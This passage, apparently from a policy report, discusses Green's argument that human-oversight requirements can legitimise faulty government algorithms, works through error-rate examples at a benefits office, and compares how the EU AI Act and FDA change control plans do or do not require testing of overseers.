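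### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, while others go further, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Those that discussed evidence usually included reservations, particularly about over-reliance.

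Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what these rules require. A rule that treats human presence as a safeguard therefore makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and when something goes wrong, they and their suppliers can blame the official who had the final say.

This can happen even if the official catches many errors. Suppose staff at a benefits office decide 4% of cases wrongly, and an algorithm would get 10% wrong. The office expects its staff to catch 90% of the algorithm's errors, which would leave 1% of decisions wrong, so it adopts the algorithm. If staff actually catch only 40%, then 6% of decisions are wrong. The review prevents four errors in every 100 cases, but the public is still worse off, because the office would not have adopted the algorithm without the review.

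Experiments on human checking support Green's claim about people fairly well, but the evidence for the claim about agencies is weaker. A survey of policies can show that governments make oversight a condition for using algorithms, but not how many agencies would have rejected the algorithms without that condition.

Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A judge who departs from a risk score because of something the algorithm could not take into account is using discretion, and the score may have been correct on the information available. Green accepts that government decisions need such discretion and does not propose abolishing human oversight, but objects to relying on it as a remedy for a bad algorithm.

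### Testing oversight before relying on it

Organisations can test whether oversight works before they depend on it, and Green proposes something similar. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, also proposes that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and that staff should regularly practise without it.

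A useful test at the benefits office would compare staff alone, the algorithm alone, and staff with the algorithm, on cases whose correct outcomes are known. Measuring only error detection could mislead the office, because catching 40% of errors may sound worthwhile. The comparison with staff alone would show that staff make better decisions without the algorithm.

A process can work well without proof that people catch the AI's mistakes, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. An agency with good evidence about the final outcome should give that evidence more weight than the detection rate, the share of the AI's mistakes that people catch. The detection rate is still useful for judging what would happen if the tool got worse. Since no short test can reproduce the effect of months of good output on the people checking it, the agency would have to repeat the test after adoption.

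Neither regime clearly requires such a test for every system. Under the AI Act, the assessment before sale covers Article 14, and Article 9 requires providers to test that their systems comply. The Act does not prescribe an experiment with overseers or set a minimum detection rate, though a provider arguably cannot show that people can oversee a system effectively without testing some people. Article 26 does not require deployers to test their own staff, and the amended duty to support "AI literacy" explicitly does not require organisations to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

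The FDA asks makers of some image-reading aids for studies that compare doctors' accuracy with and without the software. A change control plan could include a similar study, but it does not automatically require one for every update.

| Rule | Product | Process | Person with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Whether the design allows effective oversight | Oversight measures for the deployer | No set test or detection rate |
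| Article 26 | Monitoring in use | Staffing, training, logs and reports | No required test |
| Article 72 | Performance throughout its lifetime | The provider's monitoring plan | No explicit requirement |
| FDA change control plan | Results of the new version | How the company makes and tests changes | Only if the plan includes it |

In the monitor example, the company and the hospital could therefore follow every rule while the share of episodes they catch falls from 95% to 94.4%. The hospital would be unlikely to notice, because by the approximation used for Amazon's experiments, it would need records of about 21,000 episodes before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A provider could look for the fall by pooling records from many hospitals, but this would work only if the records show which patients deteriorated and whether a nurse responded in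 time. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could recommend that providers collect this information.
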